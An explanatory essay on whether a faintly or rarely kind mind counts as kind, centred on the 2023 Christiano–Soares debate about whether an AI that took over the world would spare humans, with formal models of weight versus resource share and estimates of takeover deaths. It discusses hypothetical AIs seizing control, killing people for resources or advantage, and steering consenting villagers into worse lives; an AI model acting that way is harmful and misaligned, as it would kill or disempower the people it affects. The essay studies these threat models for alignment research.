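# When a mind that is only slightly, rarely or incidentally kind counts as kind, and what its kindness is worth

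## The question, where it comes from, and five minds to judge

Kindness, in the ordinary sense, is a disposition to help others for their own sake. People are clearly kind when they help often, because they care, and give something up to do it. It is harder to judge a mind that helps only once in a hundred chances, only when it has to give up almost nothing, or only because helping suits some other plan. Whether such a mind counts as kind, and what its help is worth, are questions for ethics, the philosophy of action and moral psychology. Both questions came up in a 2023 argument on the internet forum LessWrong between Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about whether a powerful AI that had taken control of the world would leave any room for human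 beings.

### The 2023 exchange

Soares had argued in an essay that intelligence does not automatically bring cosmopolitan values, roughly a concern for the flourishing of minds unlike one's own. Christiano accepted the literal claim. He objected to the impression, which he took from this essay and others like it, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use their bodies as raw material. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

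Christiano argued from the example of cows. People, he wrote, care slightly about whether actual cows get what the cows want, beyond liking how cows look. They kill cows because it serves some other goal, and would not do it for an arbitrarily trivial reason. He thought that humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, meaning creatures that have preferences but no power to reward, punish or resist the mind they deal with. Cows would get only a small part of those resources.

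Christiano called this disposition "kindness" but admitted that the word fitted badly, and later in the thread he said he could have used a made-up word. His sense is much narrower than the ordinary one, covering only creatures that already exist and concerning what they want, which may differ from what would be good for them. He had in mind a tiny amount of kindness, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species but too little for any large sacrifice.

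Christiano's main reason to expect even that much kindness from an AI was that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, show more than a millionth. He read Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky as 90 percent confident that an AI would show less than a trillionth, and he could find no good ground for such confidence. He argued that a mind with many messy, unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and that selection hardly acts against a preference that barely disadvantages its owner. He also argued that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people had not chosen the topic of kindness because humans happen to be kind, as they might if they asked whether an AI would enjoy art. He found one opposing argument compelling, though he doubted that it succeeded. Evolution shaped human motives while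 human ancestors were still not very clever, whereas engineers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, and that training could remove kindness if kindness were a handicap in it.

Soares renamed the disposition "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. Pseudokindness means giving some resources to satisfying the preferences of weak agents that already exist. A micro-pseudokind mind gives a millionth of its resources, and a pico-pseudokind mind gives a trillionth. Soares thought the notion was underdefined, and he also objected that humans probably lack it. He said that if he were offered a cheap way to satisfy the preferences of all fish, he would rather spend the same money on helping the fish become something else. On his account, humans may well be kind without being pseudokind.

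If that reply is right and humans are not pseudokind, Christiano loses his one observed case and can no longer argue from "it has happened once". Christiano answered that ordinary people who try to help a creature, and find that the creature hates the help, try something else. Soares paraphrased Christiano as reasoning that a single observed case might justify starting with a probability near 50 percent, and that arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower it to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent. After the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He remained far more doubtful that it would do right by them. Oliver Habryka, another participant, argued that concern for existing creatures would probably not survive long reflection by a powerful mind, and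 then remarked that the standard meaning of "kindness" had probably misled him about what Christiano was claiming.

### Whether a word applies, and how much something is worth

Some of this disagreement is about what to call a disposition, and some is about what the disposition would bring. These questions can have different answers even in ordinary cases. Suppose a village's well has run dry, and a neighbour walks over with a bucket of water but spills it all at the gate. The neighbour was kind, though the village got nothing from it. If heavy rain fills the cistern that night, it is worth a great deal to the village, but nobody would call the rain kind.

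A motive may be so faint that people hesitate to call it kindness and still provide a great deal, if the mind spends its resources on the right things. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth catches roughly one part in two billion. A mind that commanded the Sun's whole output and gave away a millionth of it would be giving some two thousand times the sunlight that now falls on Earth. Even a trillionth would be nearly twenty times the energy that humanity uses today. Soares granted something close to the claim that so small a share could be enough. He wrote that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there would be a decent chance of an enjoyable future for the people now alive. His doubts were about whether an AI would satisfy them in precisely the right way.

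So a low score on one question implies nothing about the other. Someone could deny that a pico-pseudokind mind is kind and still much prefer it to a mind that gives nothing, while someone else could readily call it kind and think the resulting future poor.

### Terminal and instrumental care

Terminal care is care for another's good for its own sake, while instrumental care is care for another's good because it serves some further goal. A farmer who feeds a horse so that it can pull the plough cares about the horse's health instrumentally, and may care for it very well as long as there is ploughing to do. Soares used horses to make this point in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*. Machines took over the economic work of horses, and the horses that remain are here because some people care about them and enjoy having them around.

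The example needs some caution, because enjoying a horse's company is different from caring about the horse's good. Terminal care, in the strict sense, is care for the creature's own good. A rider who keeps a mare for the pleasure of looking at her might lose interest when she goes lame. Soares allows for this by adding that an AI would have to enjoy having people around more than it enjoyed whatever puppets it could build out of the same matter. One person can also have both sorts of care for the same horse, so a farmer who needs the plough pulled may also be fond of the animal.

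The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that the common contrast between "instrumental" and "intrinsic" value confuses two distinctions. The first is whether people value a thing as an end or for the sake of something else. The second is whether a thing's goodness is in the thing itself, which makes it intrinsic, or comes from some other source, which makes it extrinsic. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, so they do not value it merely as a means to warmth. Yet they value it for its own sake only under certain conditions, and we need not suppose that its goodness is in the coat itself.

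Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) report in *A Distinction in Value* that, on the traditional view, the two contrasts coincide, because valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives cases in which they differ. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it brings. A schemer treats a person as a mere tool, although the person has value in herself. A child loves a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though the bear has no value at all.

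Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, took it as a sign of trouble that Korsgaard draws one contrast among attitudes and the other among things, so that they hardly seem to be two distinctions in the same subject. Langton's repair is to draw both contrasts among attitudes and among things. Things can have instrumental value whether or not anyone values them, as penicillin did for millennia before anybody discovered what it could do. And people can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. Langton's Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for any effect the ring has, and her Jane puts up with a yapping chihuahua for the sake of the friend who owns it.

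"Terminal care" describes how a mind values a creature's good and leaves open how much that good is worth. A mind could value satisfying a wish for its own sake even if the wish would have been better left unsatisfied, and another could protect something of great value while regarding it purely as equipment. At the opening of the paper, reprinted in Korsgaard (1996), Korsgaard separates the goodness of objects, purposes and lives from the moral worth of characters and actions, and says she is concerned only with the former. Her distinctions therefore help in judging what a mind's help is worth, but whether the mind should be called kind is largely a question about character and needs other tools.

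### Five minds

Specific cases make the problem easier to handle. Suppose a herd of wild ponies lives in a valley, and a far more powerful mind controls the water. The ponies cannot bargain with it or fight it, and every dry summer they will suffer unless it opens a sluice. Any one of five different minds might be in charge.

An observer is unsure whether **Mind A** is kind. The observer has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.01 that A is wholly kind and 0.99 that it is indifferent to the ponies. A itself need not be faintly kind or divided. If it is kind, it will open the sluice every summer and go to real trouble to do so, but if it is indifferent, the ponies' thirst will never move it.

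**Mind B** has a one percent chance, on each occasion, of helping the ponies for their own sake. In most summers it doesn't care that they are thirsty. On the rare occasions when it does care, its concern is as real as anyone's. Even someone who knew B's character perfectly could not say what it will do next July.

**Mind C** always gives helping the ponies a weight of one millionth, where weight means how much helping counts in a mind's preferences relative to everything else it wants. C will open the sluice if it has no better use for the water, but even a very slight competing use may be enough to keep it shut. How much water the ponies get depends on this weight, what else C wants, and what it must give up to supply the water.

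An observer who has only a record of behaviour can easily be wrong about which of these minds produced it. Soares and Yudkowsky make a related point on *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their later book. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice, because many different motives could produce the same conduct. They also distinguish a mind that holds all the right values at a low weight from one that holds only some of them. Their example of the second is a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats one "best" day for ever. C's only shortcoming, as described here, is the low weight. So far as it wants anything for the ponies, it wants what they want.

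**Mind D** helps dependably because helping serves another goal. D wants to protect its buildings from fire, and the ponies graze down the brush that feeds fires. It therefore opens the sluice every summer and watches the herd's health closely. D aims at the ponies' welfare as a means, which distinguishes its help from byproduct satisfaction, in which an agent satisfies someone's preferences while aiming at something else. An example would be a mind whose leaking reservoir happens to feed the ponies' stream.

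**Mind E** cares about the ponies as part of a wider ideal in which they become wiser, gentler and longer-lived, and it waters the herd with that future in view. It may care a great deal and devote a lot of resources to them. But its concern for the ponies is an entangled value, meaning that its worth to the mind, or its effect on the mind's choices, depends on the mind's other values. A standalone value would hold whatever else the mind wanted. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that small preferences are usually entangled. They note that people who want to preserve nature would probably edit it if they could, at least by giving an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. They expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would want to make some edits too.

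E fits awkwardly into the contrast between terminal and instrumental care. A foal is closer to being part of the better valley than a tool for producing it, whereas grazing is D's tool for preventing fires. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post that builds on Korsgaard's paper, draws a distinction that fits E's case better. An object may be of ultimate concern, so that there is reason to act for its sake, or it may contribute value to something larger. E could water the ponies for either reason, and in an ordinary dry summer they would notice no difference.

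## Working out what the small number measures

The observer's credence that Mind A is kind is 0.01, Mind B helps on one occasion in a hundred, and Mind C gives the ponies a weight of one millionth. These numbers measure different things and lead to very different amounts of help, so they can't all be read as amounts of kindness. A small number could also be a share, meaning the fraction of its resources that a mind actually spends on helping others, or a fraction of sub-agents. If we picture a mind as a crowd of smaller agents, each with its own wants, the fraction of sub-agents is the proportion that wants to help.

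A credence is an observer's level of confidence, while the other quantities describe the mind being observed. In the view that Christiano attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky, the 90 percent is a credence and the trillionth is an amount of kindness. New evidence could lower the credence from 90 percent to 10 percent without any change in the AI.

Christiano grouped three of these quantities together when he explained what he meant by a degree of kindness. He asked how much of its resources a mind would allocate to helping weak agents get what they want, and how highly it weighs that part of its preferences against the rest. He also asked, if the mind can be modeled to some extent as an economy of sub-agents, what fraction of them are kind, or were kind before they bargained with the others. He said he was speaking informally, and grouping the quantities does little harm if the aim is only to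 contrast a tiny amount of kindness with none, but it matters more when someone tries to work out how much help a mind will give.

The same fraction of kind sub-agents can lead to different outcomes, depending on how the sub-agents settle disagreements. Suppose one in a million of a mind's sub-agents wants water for the ponies and the rest want it for fountains. If they decide by majority vote, the ponies get nothing. If they draw lots before each decision and the winner decides alone, the ponies get all the water about once in a million decisions, and the mind behaves like a far less helpful version of Mind B. If each sub-agent owns an equal part of the water, the ponies get a millionth of it every year.

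### From a weight to a share

The step from a weight to a share depends on how quickly extra resources lose their worth to the mind. A standard way to write this is to say that a goal which has received resources x has the value x^(1−g)/(1−g), where a higher g means that the worth of each further unit falls faster. (At g = 1 the expression breaks down, and the logarithm of x takes its place.) Let a mind have one unit of resources in all, give helping a weight w and everything else a weight 1−w, and spend a share s on helping. It then chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

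w · s^(1−g)/(1−g) + (1−w) · (1−s)^(1−g)/(1−g)

A little more spent on helping adds value at the rate w · s^(−g), and a little more spent on everything else adds value at the rate (1−w) · (1−s)^(−g). While one rate is higher than the other, the mind gains by moving resources towards the higher one. It stops when the two are equal, which happens when

s/(1−s) = (w/(1−w))^(1/g)

The derivation also shows what the weight w means. When both goals have received equal amounts, another unit spent on helping is worth w/(1−w) times as much as another unit spent on everything else. For Mind C, this ratio is about a millionth. C gives the ponies anything only because it has already spent so much on its other goals that spending more on them has lost most of its value.

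Suppose C controls a reservoir of a billion litres, and the herd has fifty ponies that each drink about twenty litres a day. The same weight of one millionth then has these results:

| g | Worth of the next unit after spending doubles | Share spent on the ponies | Water for the ponies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a quarter of what it was | about one thousandth | 1,000,000 litres |
| 1 (logarithmic value) | half of what it was | one millionth | 1,000 litres |
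| 0.5 | about 71 percent of what it was | about one trillionth | 1 millilitre |
| 0 (linear value) | unchanged | nothing | none |

At g = 2 the herd has water for nearly three years, at g = 1 it has water for a day, and at g = 0.5 it has a few drops. When value is linear, C never opens the sluice, because every litre is worth more in the fountains than in the trough, however much water the fountains already have.

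Weight and share are equal only when value is logarithmic. Sub-agents can reach the same result by bargaining. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems is the split that maximises the product of the parties' gains. If nobody gets any water without an agreement, and each sub-agent's gain is proportional to the water its cause receives, a kind fraction of one millionth secures exactly one millionth of the water. Christiano's three measures therefore agree for such a mind. They can differ by many orders of magnitude for a mind with some other g, or one whose sub-agents vote.

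### Whether slight caring brings a slight share

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that even an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could be enough to stop an AI's industrial expansion from killing most people. A reader objected in the comments that caring slightly about something does not imply spending a small percentage of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, the reader wrote, simply eats peaches rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. If saving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would still lose a galaxy of about a hundred billion stars. The reader concluded that Greenblatt must be assuming that an AI's other desires have steeply diminishing returns.

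The peach-eater is the linear case in the table. The objection is correct there, because a small weight gets no share of the budget. With logarithmic value, though, the same shopper would spend about one percent of it on apples.

The formula has no term for total wealth, so the galaxy needs separate treatment. If value diminishes at the same rate for both goals, a mind that grows a billion times richer still gives the same share. Wealth matters when the rates differ. If helping has logarithmic value and everything else has linear value, the mind spends a fixed amount on helping, w/(1−w) units, however much it owns, so the share it gives shrinks towards zero as it grows richer. If helping has linear value and everything else has logarithmic value, the mind first spends up to about 1/w units on its other goals, then gives away the rest. Mind C would start giving once it owned about a million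 units, and would give away 99.9 percent of its wealth if it owned a billion.

So the objection holds for minds that would always want more resources for their other goals. Even a small share of resources can look large to such a mind in absolute terms. Another reader estimates that the matter that keeps one person comfortably alive for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers do in about three billion years.

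Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. By a small motive he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions one actually faces, and he called the liking for apples a slight preference. He granted that a mind that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. But he argued that people often care about more than that, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The objector agreed that this described some human behaviour, and parliaments of sub-agents, but thought it fit poorly with a typical agent trained by rewarding results.

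Greenblatt's definition avoids the alleged fallacy, because he starts from a share and never has to derive one from a weight. But he then needs evidence that a small share is likely, and an argument for a small weight doesn't provide it. Christiano says that a mind with a great many unrelated preferences will probably have some kind ones, but that is a claim about which preferences the mind has, and the share could still be zero if it is true.

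### Help that is cheap and complete

A mind can give water in any quantity, but some help is all or nothing. Suppose that leaving a weak species alone means giving up a fraction c of a mind's resources, and that doing so fully satisfies its kindness. Let the mind assign value w to sparing the species and 1−w to spending all its resources on its other goals. If the value of those other goals is linear in the resources spent on them, the mind gains w and loses c(1−w) by sparing the species. It therefore spares them when w is greater than c/(1+c), which is approximately c when c is small.

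A mind with linear goals that would not give the ponies one litre of useful water may therefore still spare them, because a single act of help now satisfies all its kindness and takes few resources. The weight also means something slightly different, since it now compares all of the help with everything else the mind could have.

A weight that looks generous in absolute terms may be tiny by this standard. One reader of the Redwood Research post described an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains a thousand units from every star it uses for itself. Eight billion lives are then worth eight million stars to it, and the reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion for our sake. With the objector's round numbers of a billion reachable galaxies and a hundred billion stars in each, the AI's weight on sparing humanity is about eight parts in a hundred trillion. If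 sparing humanity took a billionth of all resources, the AI would have to give up one galaxy, which is 12,500 times as much as it would be willing to give up.

Everything then depends on c, and the available figures are guesses about technology that nobody has built. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would bring an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth liveable might slow it by closer to a month than a year. Delay loses resources because the universe is expanding and keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. That process takes billions of years, so a one-year delay loses roughly one part in ten billion of the resources.

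Greenblatt's estimates are close to these. He expected the AI to be delayed by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and to give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually reach. He thought preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (brain scans run on computers) might take about a trillionth. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

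In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculated that an AI that had enclosed the Sun in a shell of collectors would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight. The figure leaves out both delay and every other star, so it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates. Yudkowsky used it to argue against expecting mercy. He pointed out that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault will not send someone $77 just because they ask.

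A mind will not help just because helping would take few of its resources. It must also value the help more than those resources. But the Arnault example is weak evidence about how often minds value help that much. If Arnault sent $77 to one stranger, many others would soon ask him for money, and he may give far more than that to causes he likes. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and pointed out that human societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist.

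Kindness can also require a much larger sacrifice, and Redwood Research lists conditions under which a very small motive would fail. An impatient AI might lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. If it valued everything ten percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it nearly one percent, thousands of times more than a motive with a weight of a millionth would justify. Several AIs in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down together, and any one that paused alone for the sake of humans would lose much of its position. Or an AI might never get round to acting on the motive. Greenblatt noted that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small aims that need few resources and are unconnected with their other work.

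Conflict also increases what an AI would give up by sparing people. If killing them improved its chance of winning control by even one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. Greenblatt therefore thought a very small motive to spare people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself.

### The same price for three minds

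Let c be one billionth, and suppose that the helping mind's other goals have linear value. Mind C, with a weight of one millionth, values sparing a weak species about a thousand times more than what it gives up to do so, so it certainly spares the species. The observer can give Mind A only a 1 percent chance of doing the same, because A is probably indifferent. If A is kind, it will go to real trouble to help, so the size of c hardly matters.

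The answer for Mind B depends on how many occasions there are and what each one requires. Suppose there are 100 occasions, each with an independent 1 percent chance that B helps, and the species needs help only once. Ponies, for example, might need a deep well that never runs dry. The chance that B never helps is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the ponies have about a 63 percent chance of getting their well. Now suppose there are 10 dry summers, and the herd dies if the sluice stays shut in any of them. B would have to help ten times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion.

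Mind A's figure is 1 percent in both situations. Mind C helps every time in both, since even giving up a billionth ten times comes to far less than its weight. Over 100 summers, A and B would each open the sluice once on average. A has a small chance of opening it every summer and a large chance of never opening it. B's openings would probably be few and scattered. Reading "one percent kind" as an amount of help is therefore a mistake unless we also ask how the help is spread out and whether the creatures can survive the gaps.

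The reader who objected to Greenblatt with peaches and apples made a similar point about long plans. Suppose a model replaces galaxies with other things and tends to choose whatever it values more, but with some randomness. The model has some chance of preserving Earth if doing so is a single action. But if every replacement takes a plan of many steps, the model has many opportunities to switch to what it values more, and the chance that Earth survives drops sharply. A faint inclination that appears when someone asks the model a quick question might not affect the outcome of a long project.

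A and B also differ in what an observer can learn from a single good deed. If A opens the sluice one July, and only kindness could have led it to do so, the observer can be sure that A is kind and will open it again next July. If B does the same, its chance of helping next July is still 1 percent.

### Other wants about the same creatures

So far, kindness has been weighed only against what it takes to spare the species. A mind may also have other preferences about the creatures it could help. Let u be the weight it gives to something it can have only by not sparing them. It then spares them roughly when w is greater than c + u. If C gives a weight of one millionth to kindness towards the ponies and two millionths to a grudge against them, it will let them die of thirst, even though opening the sluice would take only a billionth.

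Christiano argued that because sparing people would take so few resources, even tiny preferences "one way or the other" would matter more than any resources an AI would gain from killing them. This makes a faint preference for harming people important as well as a faint preference for helping them. A participant in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI with a trillionth of concern for weak agents might not also have a trillionth of enjoyment in watching enemies suffer, or in exercising arbitrary power over others. Christiano replied that he found it quite plausible that an AI's preferences about humans would conflict with ours, and that he had been arguing only against the claim that an AI would not care either way.

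He did think spite less likely than kindness. Spite can pay off among evolving creatures, but he could not see what an AI would gain from it during training. The other participant suggested that it might arise if engineers trained many AIs against one another, or tried to teach an AI a sense of justice. Greenblatt also thought an AI was unlikely to have an active motive to kill humans. He put the chance that such motives would cause deaths on a large scale at about 8 percent, and extinction at about 4 percent.

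A more ordinary conflict than spite arises when a mind wants to use the creatures or the place where they live. An AI might want to turn Earth into a giant data centre, as Christiano suggested. Other participants imagined an AI that wanted to make Earth more beautiful or fill it with intelligent life, and that killed everyone in the process. Some of these wants will be easy to satisfy elsewhere. If the mind in the valley wants a fountain, it can probably build one over the hill and leave the ponies' water alone, so it gives up little more by sparing them. The conflict is harder to avoid when only these creatures or this valley can satisfy the want, as is always the case with spite towards the ponies.

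### How likely slight kindness is

Nobody has yet met an AI of the kind in dispute, so the observers, like someone looking at Mind A, are unsure whether it gives any weight to helping. Christiano's main evidence is the single case of humans. How much one case should shift an observer's beliefs depends on what those beliefs were beforehand, especially on how spread out they were.

Suppose two observers, before learning about humans, both put the chance that a randomly chosen intelligent mind is slightly kind at 1 percent. The first is certain that 1 mind in 100 is kind, so learning about humans doesn't change that estimate. The second is unsure how common kind minds are, and gives a 99 percent chance that only 1 in 1,000 is kind and a 1 percent chance that 9 in 10 are. Finding that humans are kind makes the 9 in 10 possibility far more probable, and raises the second observer's estimate for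 the next mind to about 81 percent. Much of Christiano's complaint was that he saw nothing to justify beliefs as narrow as the first observer's. The argument assumes that the next mind comes from the same population as humans, which his opponents deny.

Christiano summarised Yudkowsky as arguing that human kindness depends on about ten accidents of our history. For instance, our ancestors needed to trade favours and were not clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. On this view, aliens have perhaps a 5 percent chance of ending up nice, and machine-learning systems have almost none. Christiano replied that if ten independent causes each added a little kindness, humans would look less exceptional, because another species would probably have its own list of causes, and sums of many small causes tend to average out. The list would have counted strongly against him if kindness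 had needed all ten accidents at once, but he saw no sign that it did.

The essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that natural selection favoured niceness only because it went along with reproductive success, so there is no reason to expect only one way for a mind to arrive at something like it. If a very different mind developed a version with different details, people would probably not recognise it as niceness. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's concern would closely resemble ours, but a weaker reason to think that it would have no concern at all. Christiano could also point out that AIs resemble people in a way that aliens would not, because engineers train AIs to imitate humans and to act in ways that humans like. Another participant answered that an AI may understand kindness perfectly without valuing it, and estimated a chance of about 90 percent that the first superintelligent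 systems would have no kindness at all.

People who think some kindness is possible don't agree on a figure either. Christiano could imagine lowering his probability that an AI would care a little to 50 percent, but not to 10. In the comments on his own post, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind, in the sense needed to want humans alive, at roughly 50 percent. In the post itself he put the chance that it would have some small motive to keep them alive at 85 percent, but there he also counted payment from other powerful beings, such as aliens, who might want humans to survive. He thought it about 70 percent likely that such a motive would exist and be enough, since he gave a chance of about 20 percent that impatience, a race or neglect would defeat it. The reader who proposed the AI that valued stars thought it only about 1 percent likely that an AI would care about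 humans in themselves, and that any trace of such concern would probably lead a superintelligence to run crude simulated humans who praised it all day.

These credences are partly about different things. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But if the AI acted on that concern by building an improved copy of humanity, he would still say it had killed us.

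## Settling which preferences a kind mind would have to satisfy

Mind C wants the ponies to get whatever they want. That is easy to work out in a dry July, because a thirsty pony wants water. It is harder when a creature has conflicting wants, would want something else if it knew more, or will want something else in ten years. Soares raised this difficulty in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the essay that started his exchange with Christiano. He called pseudokindness underdefined and expected many ways of defining it to lead to nothing good for the people who now exist.

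### Wishes and babies

Soares imagined a pico-pseudokind AI that spends a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes. He expected that only the most careful and conscientious people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. Many wants do people no harm only because they are hard to fulfil. A man who shouts that he never wants to see his brother again will probably see him at the next family wedding and be glad of it, but a powerful AI that took him at his word would keep them from ever meeting again.

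"What someone wants" can mean several things. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for what people's choices show they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want, and extrapolated preferences are what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a version of extrapolated preferences that covers humanity as a whole. A smoker who buys a packet every morning but tells his friends he longs to quit has revealed one preference and stated another, and after enough reflection he might side with either. Another participant in these debates added more candidates, including the urges someone feels at this moment and the goals they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends. This participant suggested that an AI that served only momentary states of mind might fill the universe with copies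 of people frozen in one instant of bliss.

Soares thought a powerful AI could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubted that it would care to act on the answer. He argued that there are many ways to be pseudokind, and that following people's CEV looks like a narrow one among them.

His most awkward case is a baby. A mind that wants to satisfy the baby's preferences can find out that it wants milk, warmth and someone to hold it, but the baby has no opinion about becoming an adult. Its present preferences are consistent both with staying a contented baby forever and with growing up and gradually coming to want very different things. We could appeal to what the future adult would want, but that adult will exist only if the mind lets the baby grow up, and what the adult wants will depend on the upbringing. Nearly everyone would say that the baby should grow up, but they base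 that answer on beliefs about what is good for a child, which a rule for satisfying present preferences leaves out.

### Asking first and stopping at a refusal

Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary help sound far more delicate than it is. He imagined humans meeting a weaker species with very alien tastes that could communicate clearly and had preferences about as coherent as ours. Most people, he wrote, would consult the creatures first and drop a plan that the creatures hated. The humans would think about autonomy and self-determination, and they could avoid killing all the creatures without working out their extrapolated volition. He allowed that some utilitarians, if they acted without reflection, might "help" people in a way that most people thought as bad as murder, but he considered this peculiar to utilitarians.

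The two men applied different standards. Christiano asked whether the creatures would end up with something they considered as bad as death. Soares asked whether things would go well for them by the standards they would have reached by reflecting at the start, and he thought humans would struggle to achieve that for aliens. A helper could easily avoid anything as bad as death and still leave the creatures in a situation they would never have chosen.

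Christiano's reply also depends on the stronger party listening. In a related discussion, another participant argued that people learned to care for one another well because those who received bad care pushed back over many generations, and had enough power to make the carers change. Weak agents, by definition, lack that power. Some people heed complaints they could safely ignore. Birdwatchers, for example, back away from a nest when the parent bird is agitated. But such people may have learned to listen by living among others who could make trouble for them if they didn't, and an AI might never have had to learn it.

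Soares answered that he was worried about creatures without very consistent preferences, not really about help that its recipients hate. Such creatures might endorse every step along a path and still end up somewhere they would have rejected if someone had extrapolated their volition beforehand. He gave the example of teenagers, many of whom hold foolish philosophies and might commit to one permanently if given the power.

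Suppose a village lies below the sluice, and the mind in charge of the valley makes the villagers a series of offers. It always asks first and drops any offer they refuse. The villagers score their lives on comfort and company, each out of ten. At the start, company makes up 60 percent of the overall score and comfort 40 percent. Each time they accept an offer, they rely on one another a little less, and the weight of company falls by 20 percentage points before the next offer.

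| Stage | Comfort | Company | Score by the villagers' original priorities | How they judge the next offer when it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village as it was | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 beats 6.6, so they accept |
| The mind carries their water | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 beats 6.8, so they accept |
| The mind also settles their disputes | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.8 beats 7.6, so they accept |
| Each villager lives apart, with everything supplied | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | No further offer |

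The villagers agree every time, and they are right to by their own priorities at that moment. They end up with lives they would have scored at 5.4 when they began, well below the old village's 6.6. But they wouldn't want to go back, because the old village scores only 4.2 by the priorities they had when they took the last offer.

The villagers' answer depends on when the mind asks and what it asks about. If it asks only about the next offer each time, they accept every one, up to and including the separate houses. If it describes all the offers at the start and asks where to stop, they let it carry the water and refuse everything after that. If it waits until the end and asks whether they are glad, they say yes.

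Stopping at a refusal gives no protection here, because nobody refuses. But the case works only because the villagers' priorities shift. If people know what each stage is like and rank the stages consistently, and their ranking never changes, then those who prefer each stage to the one before must also prefer the last to the first. So Soares's rejoinder works only if people are inconsistent, ill-informed or changeable, as most of us are, and if there is some reason to think the change is bad. A woman who takes up the violin at a friend's suggestion may end up with tastes she would once have laughed at, and be no worse off for it. She agreed to every step, as the villagers did, so consent alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

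A kind helper, in the usual sense of the word, would surely mention where the offers were leading. A mind strong enough to run the valley could see that far better than the villagers, and telling them would take almost none of its resources. The danger is greatest with a mind that wants people's agreement but doesn't care how well they understand what they are agreeing to. Soares found it much easier to believe that most minds engineers could build would care slightly about satisfying preferences "in some sense" than that they would care about extrapolating those preferences correctly. Christiano could still point out that the villagers survive, in a condition they would once have regretted but would hardly have thought as bad as death.

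### What a better-informed self would want

One participant suggested that a helper who cares about someone's preferences can also care about how that person would choose to reflect on them, since this is just one more preference. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, develops a similar idea about a person's good. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, since A may badly need information that A+ already has.

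Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to drink clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. Elsewhere, in a definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, Railton also requires the imagined self to be free of cognitive error. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, in which a desire is rational if it would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only the available information, whereas Railton requires full information.

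On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his circumstances. Lonnie-Plus, the imagined adviser, only responds to those facts, so a mind that knew them could work out what Lonnie needs without asking him. A very powerful helper could come close to knowing them. This makes the account useful to such a helper but also rather alarming, because it gives the helper grounds for overriding what Lonnie says.

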